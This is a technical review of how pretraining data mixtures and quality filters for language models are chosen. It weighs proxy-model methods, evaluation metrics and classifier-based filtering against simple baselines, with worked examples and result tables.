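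The minimum is exactly the best training mixture if models are flexible enough to learn every domain perfectly. A perfect model of a mixture gives each text the weighted sum in the formula, so the best shares don't depend on model size. This assumes that capacity doesn't matter, which conflicts with the evidence that small models may lack the capacity to learn rare facts.

In practice, the proxies were far from perfect. Each had 160 million parameters and trained on under 5 million tokens, and together they used 0.15% of the compute of the 410-million-parameter target run. The mixtures chosen with them still lowered the target's loss on all four tasks tested, though accuracy didn't always improve. Thudi and colleagues leave open why such weak proxies are good enough.

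### Adjusting the mixture during the main run

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, use no proxy at all. Their method, ADO, repeatedly fits a curve to the target model's own loss on each domain k after n training samples:

lossₖ = εₖ + βₖ × n^(−αₖ)

The expected fall in loss from one more sample is αₖ × (lossₖ − εₖ) / n. Suppose web text has a loss of 3.0, a floor ε of 2.6 and an α of 0.3, while code has a loss of 1.5, a floor of 1.1 and an α of 0.5. Ignoring the common factor 1/n, web text scores 0.12 and code scores 0.20, so code gets priority although its loss is lower. ADO multiplies each score by the domain's natural share and by the square root of its recent share, so a domain gets less credit for progress if it supplied little of the recent data. It then smooths the shares over time. The procedure added about 20 minutes to a run of three and a half days.

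ADO assumes that the domains worth training on are those where loss is falling fastest. It ignores how training on one domain affects performance on another, so it can't give code more weight for its possible benefit to reasoning. Aioli's online method estimates these effects between domains.

Part of the motivation for ADO was a test on Pythia, a family of public models in many sizes. Jiang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the smaller models and found that, with only a few sizes, forecasts of the larger models' loss had high variance. Forecasts for single domains were even worse. But the test didn't compare mixtures, and an error that affects all mixtures equally would not change which one a developer picks. ADO's own schedules are more direct evidence, because they differed with model size. At 124 million parameters, GitHub's share started high and later fell, whereas at 1.3 billion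 it dropped quickly and then rose towards the end.

RegMix-D, Zhao and colleagues' extension of RegMix, changes the mixture during the run but still uses tiny proxy models. It fits its regression to each proxy's whole loss curve instead of only the final loss, as RegMix does. The regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the training step, the mixture and the current loss. The target model starts on the Pile's default mixture and switches five times, each time to the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

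An offline version plans all the switches in advance by feeding its predictions back into the regression. An online version uses the target model's measured loss, multiplied by 1.41 to allow for the thousandfold difference in size. The offline version scored 48.1% and the online version 48.4%, compared with 47.4% for RegMix's fixed mixture, so about two thirds of the gain came without feedback from the target model.

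Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that RegMix-D makes the same transfer assumption as RegMix. It also assumes that the target's loss curve looks like a proxy's, stretched from 1,000 steps to 25,000. The experiment used one run per method. It didn't include a fixed mixture with the schedule's average shares, so the gain could come from those averages rather than from changing the mixture over time.

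### When a larger run is worth its price

Bayesian optimisation chooses each experiment based on the results so far. It commonly uses a Gaussian process, which treats the values of an unknown function as jointly normal and assumes that similar inputs have correlated values. This gives predictions with error bars. Measuring one mixture shifts the predictions for similar mixtures and narrows their error bars.

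Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, add model size as an input. Their correlations are equivalent to assuming that

score = target's score + (1 − s)^(1+δ) × deviation

where s runs from 0 for the smallest model to 1 for the target. The target's score and the deviation are both unknown, smooth functions of the mixture. If the deviation were the same for every mixture, the ranking would never change with size. The method instead allows the best mixture to move, provided that the deviation shrinks along this one curve as models grow.

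The method chooses the mixture and model size for the next run that offer the most information, per unit of compute, about the best score attainable at the target size. A simpler calculation for the target-size score of a single mixture shows how this works. Suppose that true scores at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.9, that the noise in a run is a quarter as large as the spread of true scores, and that a large run takes 100 times as much compute as a small one. The table gives the information gained per unit of compute, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

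| Small runs so far | Another small run | A large run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.719 | 0.0142 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.0078 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0073 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.0072 |

After four small runs, the large run is a better use of compute than another small one. More small runs would average out their noise, but they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the imperfect correlation between small-model and large-model results.

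Chen and colleagues tested the method by looking up the results of completed runs instead of training new models. On the RegMix runs, the search found the best of the 1-billion-parameter mixtures using 7.7 units of compute, where one unit appears to be a single 1-billion-parameter run. A version limited to one model size needed 24 units, and the best competing method needed 45. The search would still take as much compute as several full-size runs, so a developer with enough compute for only one run at target size would have to search at smaller sizes and trust the result to transfer.

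The other test used fine-tuning runs on mixtures of 17 instruction datasets, with models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The search started almost entirely with the smallest models and gradually moved to the largest. It took less than half the time of the single-size version. In this test, searching only at 0.5 billion parameters led to a score of 59.19% at 7 billion, slightly below the 59.35% from searching at 7 billion directly.

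*Data Mixture Optimization* describes a related framework that also chooses how many steps to train each model. In a simulator built from 472 training runs of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, the framework was 2.6 times faster than a standard multi-size Bayesian search and 3.3 times faster than random search.

### Gradient search with a single proxy

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, reduce the cost of the proxy stage without removing it. They sample all domains equally and multiply each domain's loss by its share, which gives the same expected loss as sampling in proportion to the shares. The shares then become ordinary numbers that gradient descent can adjust. After one training step at learning rate η, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to domain i's share is

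−η × (validation gradient · gradient on domain i)

so gradient descent adjusts the shares by nearly the same score that DoGE uses when it has a specified target. FastMix adds a small penalty for uneven shares and includes some of the training loss in its goal.

With one proxy of nominally 1 million parameters, the search took 1.3 GPU-hours, compared with 71.9 for CLIMB and 720.5 for RegMix. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% on 14 tasks, ahead of CLIMB at 47.5% and RegMix at 47.2%.

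FastMix still needs the proxy's choice to transfer, and it also assumes that the effect of one step predicts the effect of a long run. Its proxy trains with rescaled losses, which Xie and colleagues suspected of harming DoReMi's larger proxies. Tan and colleagues themselves advise caution with proxies below 0.5 billion parameters. They found that such proxies gave noisy shares on industrial data with both FastMix and RegMix.

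### Using small models to learn an order

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, aim to bring each of several skills up to a required level with as few training tokens as possible. After each round of training, their controller gives more data to the skills furthest below that level. They record the sequence of data shares for a 70-million-parameter model and replay it on a 12-billion-parameter model. Before the replay, they train the larger model for three rounds with equal shares to find the point in the sequence that matches its progress.

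The assumption is that small and large models meet the same bottlenecks in the same order, but at different speeds. Over eight runs on five simple question-answering skills, the replay used 39.4% fewer tokens than training with equal shares, or 37.6% fewer after counting the small model's training. Running the controller directly on the large model also used 39.4% fewer tokens.

A second experiment, on five academic subjects, tested whether the order mattered. Replaying one small model's sequence saved 60.3% of training rounds. Using the sequence's average shares throughout saved 10.3%, and reversing the sequence saved 6.0%. The 60.3% is a favourable case, since replaying a separate small model's sequence for each large run saved 38.8%.

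Choi and colleagues also audited RegMix on the question-answering skills. As the search grew, the chosen mixture kept improving for the 70-million-parameter proxy but not consistently for the 12-billion-parameter target. RegMix's fixed mixture still saved 40.1% of the target's tokens in three runs, or 23.8% after counting the search. The replay saved 35.3% on that second measure, so its advantage over RegMix came from needing less search. All these runs gave pretrained models a little extra training, on the order of 100,000 tokens each in the question-answering test. That is very far from choosing data for pretraining.

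### Results against simple baselines

| Method | Target in this comparison | Simple baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMix | 8B | equal shares | average rank 29.0 against 41.7 |
| MergeMix | 8B | natural proportions | 58.4% against 54.2% |
| MixMin | 410M | equal shares and natural proportions | loss 1% to 5% lower |
| ADO | 1.3B | natural proportions | 59.0% against 58.5% |
| RegMix-D | 1B | the Pile's default | 48.4% against 44.8% |
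| ADMIRE-BayesOpt | 7B, fine-tuning | hand-tuned mixture | higher accuracy |
| FastMix | 1B | hand-tuned mixture | higher accuracy |
| Order replay | 12B, extra training | equal shares | 39.4% fewer tokens |

Some of these baselines are much easier to beat than others. In Jiang and colleagues' test at 124 million parameters, natural proportions scored 46.3%, ahead of both the Pile's default mixture (45.4%) and DoReMi's (45.5%). ADO's half-point lead over natural proportions at 1.3 billion parameters is therefore harder to achieve than it looks, although natural proportions gave a slightly lower loss on the Pile itself. The comparisons for RegMix-D and FastMix don't include a model trained on Pile-CC alone, which nearly matched RegMix in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

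MergeMix also scored slightly higher than a mixture that its developers had tuned by hand for a production model (57.9%) and a regression fitted to the runs from that tuning (58.1%). Because these leads are small, its main benefit is that the search uses a hundredth as many tokens.

DeMix's better average rank at 8 billion parameters came with a trade-off. Compared with equal shares, its mixture raised the average mathematics score from 18.5% to 29.7% and the code score from 24.6% to 27.4%, but lowered the general score from 62.1% to 60.8%. Which mixture is better depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

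## Whether the measured score matches what the model is for

The fourth premise is that a model with a better score in the search will also be better for its intended purpose. This premise can fail in three ways. A lower loss on held-out text may not bring higher benchmark accuracy. Data that looks best on tasks small models can do may not be best for tasks that only large models can do. Finally, higher benchmark accuracy may not make the model more useful.

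### From loss on held-out text to benchmark accuracy

The *Domain2Vec* experiments showed that the ranking of mixtures changes with the validation text, so a developer who minimises a loss must first decide which text to measure it on. For RegMix, Liu and colleagues chose Pile-CC. Loss on Pile-CC tracked benchmark accuracy better than loss on Wikipedia did, even though many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, and its correlation with HellaSwag accuracy was close to 1. When the team measured loss on pages from 100 separate websites, the losses for more than 85% of the sites correlated very strongly with the Pile-CC loss. They suggest that web text works well because it covers so many topics.

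None of the 13 tasks in RegMix tests code or mathematics, and RegMix warns that the Pile-CC loss may not suit every task. Even on some reading tasks, RegMix's mixture did not score best. On MultiRC, which asks questions about short passages, it scored 51.7%, compared with 54.3% for the Pile's default mixture and 50.3% for Pile-CC alone.

The choice of validation text can also reverse a comparison between two training sets. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted benchmark accuracy against loss for models trained on C4 or RedPajama. They measured the loss once on C4 and once on text in 100 programming languages.

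| Benchmark | Loss measured on | Better training data at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | C4 | no difference |
| HellaSwag | code | C4 |
| CoQA | C4 | RedPajama |
| CoQA | code | C4 |

Changing the text used to measure loss doesn't change the models or their accuracies. The large amount of code in RedPajama probably explains the HellaSwag result. Training on that code lowers a model's loss on code but does little to help it choose the sensible ending to a passage. A developer who ranked the two datasets by loss on code could therefore choose the one whose models do worse on HellaSwag.

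Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this dependence with more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training). They related a model's validation loss to its task loss, which is its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions:

task loss = K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model can reach with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings hardly moved it, and replacing a Llama model with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, moved it only slightly.

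Models trained on the same data to the same validation loss should therefore do about equally well on tasks, but a data team compares models trained on different data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues conclude that small runs have limited ability to predict how changing the data affects large models. That seems too pessimistic for two reasons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared whole corpora, such as C4 and the Pile, whereas the near-perfect correlation for HellaSwag came from different mixtures of the same sources. A developer can also score proxies on the tasks themselves, which ordered about 80% of pairs correctly in DataDecide.

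### How often accuracy follows loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how many benchmarks improve predictably as the loss falls. They used 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) and looked for a close fit to

accuracy = a × exp(c × loss) + b

Accuracy rose smoothly on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) as models improved. On the other 28, it declined, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

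The original paper claimed only that the average over many tasks is predictable, and left single tasks to future work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites later evidence that, under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. The trend can also depend on details of the test. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA improved smoothly for the DataDecide models but rose and fell in the 2024 experiments, which gave fewer answer choices. The 39% therefore reflects one experimental set-up more than language models in general.

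Small models can also rank datasets correctly when the accuracy curve is irregular, as long as accuracy rises and falls with model size in the same way for every dataset. But if accuracy jumps suddenly between the proxy's size and the target's, the proxies all score at chance, and their accuracy can't show which dataset is better.

### Tasks that small models can't do

Accuracy on coding problems can hide real differences between data recipes. Suppose a correct program has 50 tokens and the model must get every one right. A small model trained on recipe A gets each token right with probability 0.80, and one trained on recipe B with probability 0.85. Their chances of writing the whole program are 0.001% and 0.03%, so both will almost certainly score zero on a test of 200 problems. If larger models trained on the same recipes have token probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98, they will score about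 22% and 36%. At the small size, only the token probabilities showed that recipe B was better.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) prefers loss to accuracy for single tasks for a related reason: accuracy may not rise above chance until the loss has fallen to a certain level. For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues compared accuracy with four scores based on the probabilities a model gives the answers. The example below applies them to one question with four possible answers, using invented numbers.

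| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Total probability of all four answers | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Correct answer's share of the total | 33% | 50% |
| Margin over the likeliest wrong answer | −0.005 | +0.004 |
| Accuracy | wrong | right |

Model A assigns higher probability to all four answers, perhaps because it was trained on more text on the subject, but only model B ranks the correct one first. At most small scales, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers predicted the target ranking at least as well as any other score, even though neither measures whether the correct answer ranks first. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects how much text on the task's subject a model was trained on.

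With these scores, runs using 0.01% of the target's compute ordered more than 80% of recipe pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the code benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. On the code benchmarks, small models' accuracy had predicted the ranking little better than guessing. The target ranking was still based on accuracy, so the new scores helped predict the original measure.

The advantage disappears as the proxy approaches the target's size. Once the proxy's compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy and the scores that penalise wrong answers tended to overtake the two simpler scores, which sometimes became less reliable. A developer who can train fairly large proxies should therefore compare several scores.

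### Why changing the target is a retreat

The remedy failed for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and a set of harder competition problems. No score from the small models predicted the accuracy ranking at 1 billion parameters much better than guessing, probably because models of that size solve so few of these problems that chance largely determines how they rank. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the large models, as well as the small ones, by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose above 80%.

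This result is weaker than the one for code. The developer wants to know which recipe produces a large model that solves more problems, but the score measures how much probability the model assigns to the written solutions. A recipe with many pages laid out like those solutions could score higher without helping the model to reason. The high agreement shows that the ranking by probability holds from one model size to another, but not that ranking the recipes by problems solved would give the same order.

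A developer who plans to train a 30-billion-parameter model doesn't care how many problems a 1-billion-parameter model solves, and the smaller model's probabilities may predict the final result better than its accuracy does. That is an argument for scoring the smaller model by its probabilities instead. DataDecide can't test whether they predict better because its largest models have 1 billion parameters, and Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether the change can be justified.

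The same question applies to *Olmix*, which uses BPB on correct answers for both the proxies and the 1-billion-parameter targets. The 11.6% improvement Chen and colleagues report is in BPB, so it doesn't measure how many more questions the model answers correctly.

### What makes a benchmark usable

Magnusson and colleagues use two measurements on the 150-million-parameter models to explain much of why some benchmarks predict better than others. Noise is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds, averaged over recipes. Spread is the standard deviation between the recipes' mean scores. MMLU predicts well because its noise is low, and ARC Easy predicts well because its spread is wide.

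A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose that the recipes' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, that each run adds independent noise with standard deviation n, and that the true order is the same at the target size. With one run per recipe, the share of pairs in the right order is

1/2 + arctan(s/n)/π

| Spread divided by noise | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
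| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |

Averaging three runs per recipe divides the noise by √3, which raises 75% to 83%. Changing the score can help more and takes no extra training. DataDecide found that results on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict from the accuracy of small models of any size, but that the recipes differed widely when scored by the probability given to the correct answer. In the RegMix experiments, the best and worst of 64 mixtures differed by only 1.5 points on SocialIQA and by 14.6 on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

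These figures also show that tasks don't have equal influence on a plain average of accuracies. Lambada can move a mixture's average almost ten times as much as SocialIQA can. A benchmark with a high ratio of spread to noise gives repeatable results, but they may not be relevant to what the model is for. For example, a score that depended mainly on how answers are formatted could have little noise and a wide spread.

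### What an average over 52 tasks rewards

An average over many tasks gives more weight to the kinds of task it includes most often. Of the 52 tasks that Chen and colleagues average, 19 test code and 7 test mathematics. Seventeen of the code tasks are versions of a single benchmark, MBPP, in different programming languages, and they make up about a third of the average. MMLU covers more than 50 academic subjects but counts as four tasks, or 8% of the average.

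The earlier example with web text and code shows what such counting can do. With p as the share of web text, every question-answering task had a BPB of 0.8 + exp(−2p), and every code task had 0.5 + exp(−(1 − p)). If question-answering tasks make up a fraction w of the average, the best web share is

p = (1 + ln(2w/(1 − w)))/3

Suppose the developer starts with ten tasks of each kind, then adds ten more code tasks by translating the original ten into another programming language.

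| Tasks in the average | Best web share | Question-answering BPB | Code BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 question answering, 10 code | 56.4% | 1.124 | 1.147 |
| 10 question answering, 20 code | 33.3% | 1.313 | 1.013 |
| 20 question answering, 10 code | 79.5% | 1.004 | 1.315 |

The share of web text in the chosen mixture falls by 23 percentage points, although the model's purpose hasn't changed. On the original 20 tasks, the new mixture averages 1.163 instead of 1.135. This 0.028 increase is larger than the 0.025 that the repetition cap added in the same example, and far larger than the effect of a slightly inaccurate surrogate.

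The *Olmix* mixture for 64 domains moved in the direction that its tasks would suggest. The table compares it with the natural mixture.

| Domain | Natural share | Chosen share |
|---|---|---|
| Code in 15 languages | 2.2% | 18.7% |
| Python (included above) | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Web pages about politics | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| Web pages about entertainment | 7.1% | 5.6% |

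The share of mathematical pages stopped at 13.6% because only 34 billion tokens of them were available, and four passes through those supply at most 136 billion tokens of a 1 trillion token run. The weights may not explain the whole shift, since code and mathematics could also help with other tasks.

Because *Olmix* fits a separate formula to each task, a developer can check how much the task weights affect the mixture without training another proxy. For example, weighting mathematics, code and question answering equally would raise the weight of mathematics from 13% to 33% and lower that of question answering from about 50% to 33%. Equal weights are no more neutral than the original ones, but if the mixture changed a lot, the choice of weights would deserve as much care as the choice of surrogate.

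Chen and colleagues defend BPB by citing earlier findings that it correlates with downstream performance across abilities and model families, and is a sound basis for decisions with small models. These findings support using BPB to measure each ability, but they don't show how to weigh one ability against another. Including weak models also raises the correlation, just as including poor mixtures does.

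### Tests on tasks left out of the search

Researchers can check for overfitting to one set of benchmarks by testing the chosen data on others. The mixtures from CLIMB and from Belenki and colleagues both did well on such a test.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, although it selects individual documents instead of setting mixture shares. Its method, BETR, ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the highest-ranked ones. One version used training examples from ten standard benchmarks, and another used examples from 39 others. The paper tested both versions on the ten standard benchmarks, in experiments with more than 500 models.

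The version aimed at the ten benchmarks matched DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered web dataset, with a little under half the compute. The version aimed at the other 39 still matched or beat the baselines on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. But models trained on data chosen for the ten standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks at the expense of broader abilities. It therefore seems safer to choose data using a varied set of tasks than a narrow one, and translating one benchmark into more programming languages adds little variety.

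Even the left-out tasks in these experiments are benchmarks, many of them short questions with known answers. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* describes benchmark performance as a proxy for users' experience, and none of the mixing experiments described so far measured that experience. A developer building a writing assistant, for instance, would have to add tests of long-form writing before the search could select data that helps with it.

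## Quality filters: what a classifier's score selects

Before a developer sets a mixture, filters have usually removed most of the web text. DCLM, for example, starts with a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and ends with 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. The last step is often a quality classifier. Scoring a page takes less compute than even a tiny proxy run, because it doesn't require training a language model on the page. The score also has to remain reliable under heavy selection, since the developer ranks billions of pages by it and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

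### From a trusted set to a cut-off

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose a trusted set, a small collection of text that the developer considers good, such as encyclopaedia articles or careful answers to questions.
2. Turn every document into numbers, either with an embedding model or with fastText, a simpler and faster program that works from words and short word sequences.
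3. Train a classifier to tell trusted documents from an equal number of crawled ones. Its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a document came from the trusted set.
4. Score a sample of the crawl to find the cut-off that only the desired share of documents exceeds, such as the top 10%.
5. Score the whole crawl and keep the documents above the cut-off.

The classifier's training labels record only which collection a document came from. To find out whether a language model learns anything useful from the chosen pages, the developer has to train models on them, and so must again decide how large those models need to be.

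### The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM by applying simple rules against spam and repetition, removing duplicates, and then running a fastText classifier. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random pages from the cleaned crawl. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of largely machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5).

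DataComp-LM compared types of quality filter by training models with 1.4 billion parameters and averaging their scores over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Models scored 30.2 with the fastText filter, 28.6 when a language model judged whether each page was useful, and 27.5 with no quality filter. A linear classifier on embeddings gave 27.2, slightly below that baseline.

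For the trusted set and the cut-off, they used models with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens.

| Trusted set | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 10% | 34.7 |

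The choice of trusted set mattered more than the cut-off. RefinedWeb, a public dataset filtered with rules but no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same size, so filtering towards Wikipedia alone brought no visible benefit.

These runs are large for a data experiment, but each takes only about 3% of the compute of a 7-billion-parameter run on 5 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues also checked whether smaller models could have replaced the 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Across ten datasets, the Pearson correlation with the larger models' scores was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.96 for those with 1.4 billion, and 0.98 for those with 2.8 billion.

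In that test, the pool of crawled text was about 57 times as large as the training run at every model size, so high-scoring pages were no scarcer for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer trains for much longer on the same crawl and has to repeat those pages or accept lower-scoring ones.

FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's grades in place of a trusted set. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They fitted a linear regression on embeddings to 410,000 of these grades and applied it to 15 trillion tokens, because running Llama on every page would have taken far too much compute. On the remaining 50,000 pages, the regression was fairly good at identifying those Llama had graded 3 or higher, with an F1 score (which combines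 missed pages and false alarms) of 82%.

The team compared cut-offs using models with 1.71 billion parameters. They chose a cut-off grade of 3, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, because it best balanced scores on knowledge and reasoning tests against scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag. After training on 350 billion tokens, accuracy was 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% without the filter.

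The result depends on what the developer asks the judge. Penedo and colleagues told it to judge pages with primary and middle school in mind, because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reused their prompt with a different selection method and beat random sampling on eight tasks. Its comparison with the FineWeb-Edu method was inconclusive because the two used different language models as judges.

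### Why a high score doesn't mean a typical document

It is natural to read a classifier's score as likeness to the trusted set, but Nait Saada and colleagues show that this is wrong. Let p_HQ be how common a kind of document is in the trusted set (HQ for high quality) and p_LQ how common it is in the crawl (LQ for low quality). The best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers from each, gives the score

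s = p_HQ / (p_HQ + p_LQ) = r / (1 + r), where r = p_HQ / p_LQ

The score rises with r, so it ranks documents by how much more common they are in the trusted set than in the crawl. As an example, we can compare a short biography with a solved chemistry exercise, using invented figures for how common each kind of document is.

| | Biography | Chemistry exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the trusted set | 10% | 2% |
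| Share of the crawl | 5% | 0.02% |
| Ratio r | 2 | 100 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Biographies are five times as common as exercises in the trusted set, but exercises score far higher because the crawl has almost none. A cut-off of 0.9 removes every biography, while a cut-off of 0.6 keeps both kinds in the crawl's proportions, 250 biographies to each exercise. No cut-off reproduces the trusted set's five-to-one ratio.

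Importance sampling reproduces the target proportions by drawing documents from the crawl with probability proportional to r. Each exercise is then 50 times as likely to be drawn as each biography, so the ratio of biographies to exercises falls from 250 to one in the crawl to five to one in the sample.

Because the score is a ratio, it also depends on the classifier's negative examples. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, replaced the random crawled pages with harder negatives, which a first classifier had ranked above the median but below the top quarter. Such pages tend to be fluent but uninformative. Average accuracy in French rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, although redrawing the classifier's training sample could change French results by about as much.

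Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, because their inputs are embeddings or word counts rather than whole documents. The analysis also doesn't cover FineWeb-Edu, whose regression predicts a grade without comparing documents with the crawl.

### Better on the benchmark, worse on the trusted set

*The Data-Quality Illusion*, an Apple paper that first appeared in 2025, tested this analysis by training 350-million-parameter models on filtered web text. The filters used five trusted sets and many cut-offs, and always left enough text to avoid repetition. For most trusted sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy kept rising as the filter became stricter. With a trusted set of mathematical web pages, accuracy eventually dipped, probably because the selection had become too specialised.

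As filtering became stricter, the loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose. It should have kept falling if stricter filtering kept bringing the data closer to that set. With two of the trusted sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the trusted set worse than models trained on the unfiltered crawl. The one exception was a filter that used ARC-Easy questions as its trusted set, for which loss and accuracy improved together.

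To see where the loss came from, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted the KnowledgePile documents into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. The filter therefore favors text like the highest-scoring trusted documents. Trusted documents that resemble ordinary web pages, like the biographies in the example, have little influence on what it selects.

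Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters work mainly by removing bad text. Their measurements fit at least as well with another explanation, that the filters move the data towards the style and subject matter of exam questions. Questions from ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, made the best trusted set for that benchmark, and the high-scoring parts of KnowledgePile were the ones whose embeddings lay closest to ARC-Easy. Most of the experiments use only this benchmark, so they can't separate the two explanations.

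### The data-conditioning test

If a classifier's score measured quality in a general sense, high-scoring text should be better training material even for predicting low-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues turn this into a definition. A clean dataset is better "data-conditioned" than a dirty one if

loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

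With unlimited text and perfect training, a model trained on clean text could at best tie with a model trained on dirty text when both are tested on dirty text, because the model trained on dirty text would already have the lowest possible loss. If training on clean text gives a lower loss, it must be because clean text is easier to learn from in a limited run.

The team first applied the test to text whose quality they controlled by shuffling the words in a chosen share of documents. Training on text with fewer shuffled documents generally gave a lower loss, even on text with more of them. The exception was training on text with no shuffled documents, probably because a model has to see some to predict them.

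Models trained on pages with high classifier scores did not generally predict low-scoring pages better than models trained on the low-scoring pages themselves. The score therefore behaves more like a measure of style or subject than of how easy text is to learn from.

A filter that fails this test can still be useful, because a developer may not care how well the model predicts shop listings. But the failure means that the discarded pages contain something a model can't learn from the kept pages, which matters for models with enough capacity to learn it.

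The test seems to transfer between scales, but the team showed this only for shuffled text, where the difference in quality is extreme. They fitted scaling laws to models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found that the same pairs of datasets mostly passed as models grew, though fewer passed with more training tokens.

### When stricter filtering made models worse

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, gave an early warning about relying on such scores. Gao imitated the filter behind GPT-3, with OpenWebText2 as the trusted set. This filter has no fixed cut-off. It keeps a page if a random number exceeds one minus the page's score. With the usual version of the random draw, the probability of keeping a page with score s is

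(2 − s)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. At α = 1, a page scoring 0.9 stays 91% of the time and one scoring 0.1 stays 53% of the time. At α = 8, these figures are 47% and 0.6%.

Gao tested six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 40 gigabytes, from each setting. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. On almost every task, the strictest filter was not the best.

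Gao suspected that strict filtering was an example of Goodhart's law, selecting for resemblance to pages that Reddit users link to. To test this, Gao used a second classifier to estimate what share of the remaining documents read like books. This share should have grown if the filter was selecting good writing in general, but it stayed about level until the filter was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear at a looser setting. Accuracy also fell on Lambada, which uses book-like passages, and on a test of biomedical questions, in each case at a somewhat stricter setting than the matching text did.

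DCLM seems to contradict this, since its strictest cut-off was the best of the three. The main difference is probably the trusted set. DCLM's filter also did badly when its trusted set was OpenWebText2, which Gao used. Li and colleagues had also cleaned the crawl before applying the classifier. DCLM's three cut-offs were all between 10% and 20%, so its results don't show where a stricter filter would start to do harm.

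*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares trusted sets within a single method, BETR, using 7-billion-parameter models and always keeping the top 10% of tokens. The table gives average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks.

| Text the filter aims at | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 56.0% |
| GitHub | 52.3% |
| Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 60.2% |
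| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% |

Later filters thus did better largely because their developers found better trusted sets by trying candidates and checking benchmark results. This moves the risk that Gao identified from the classifier to the benchmarks. BETR's trade-off between its target benchmarks and broader abilities, described in the previous section, is an example. In longer runs, models aimed at the ten standard benchmarks scored higher on those than models trained with DCLM's filter (66.5% versus 64.8%), but lower on the 39 others (44.2% versus 46.3%).

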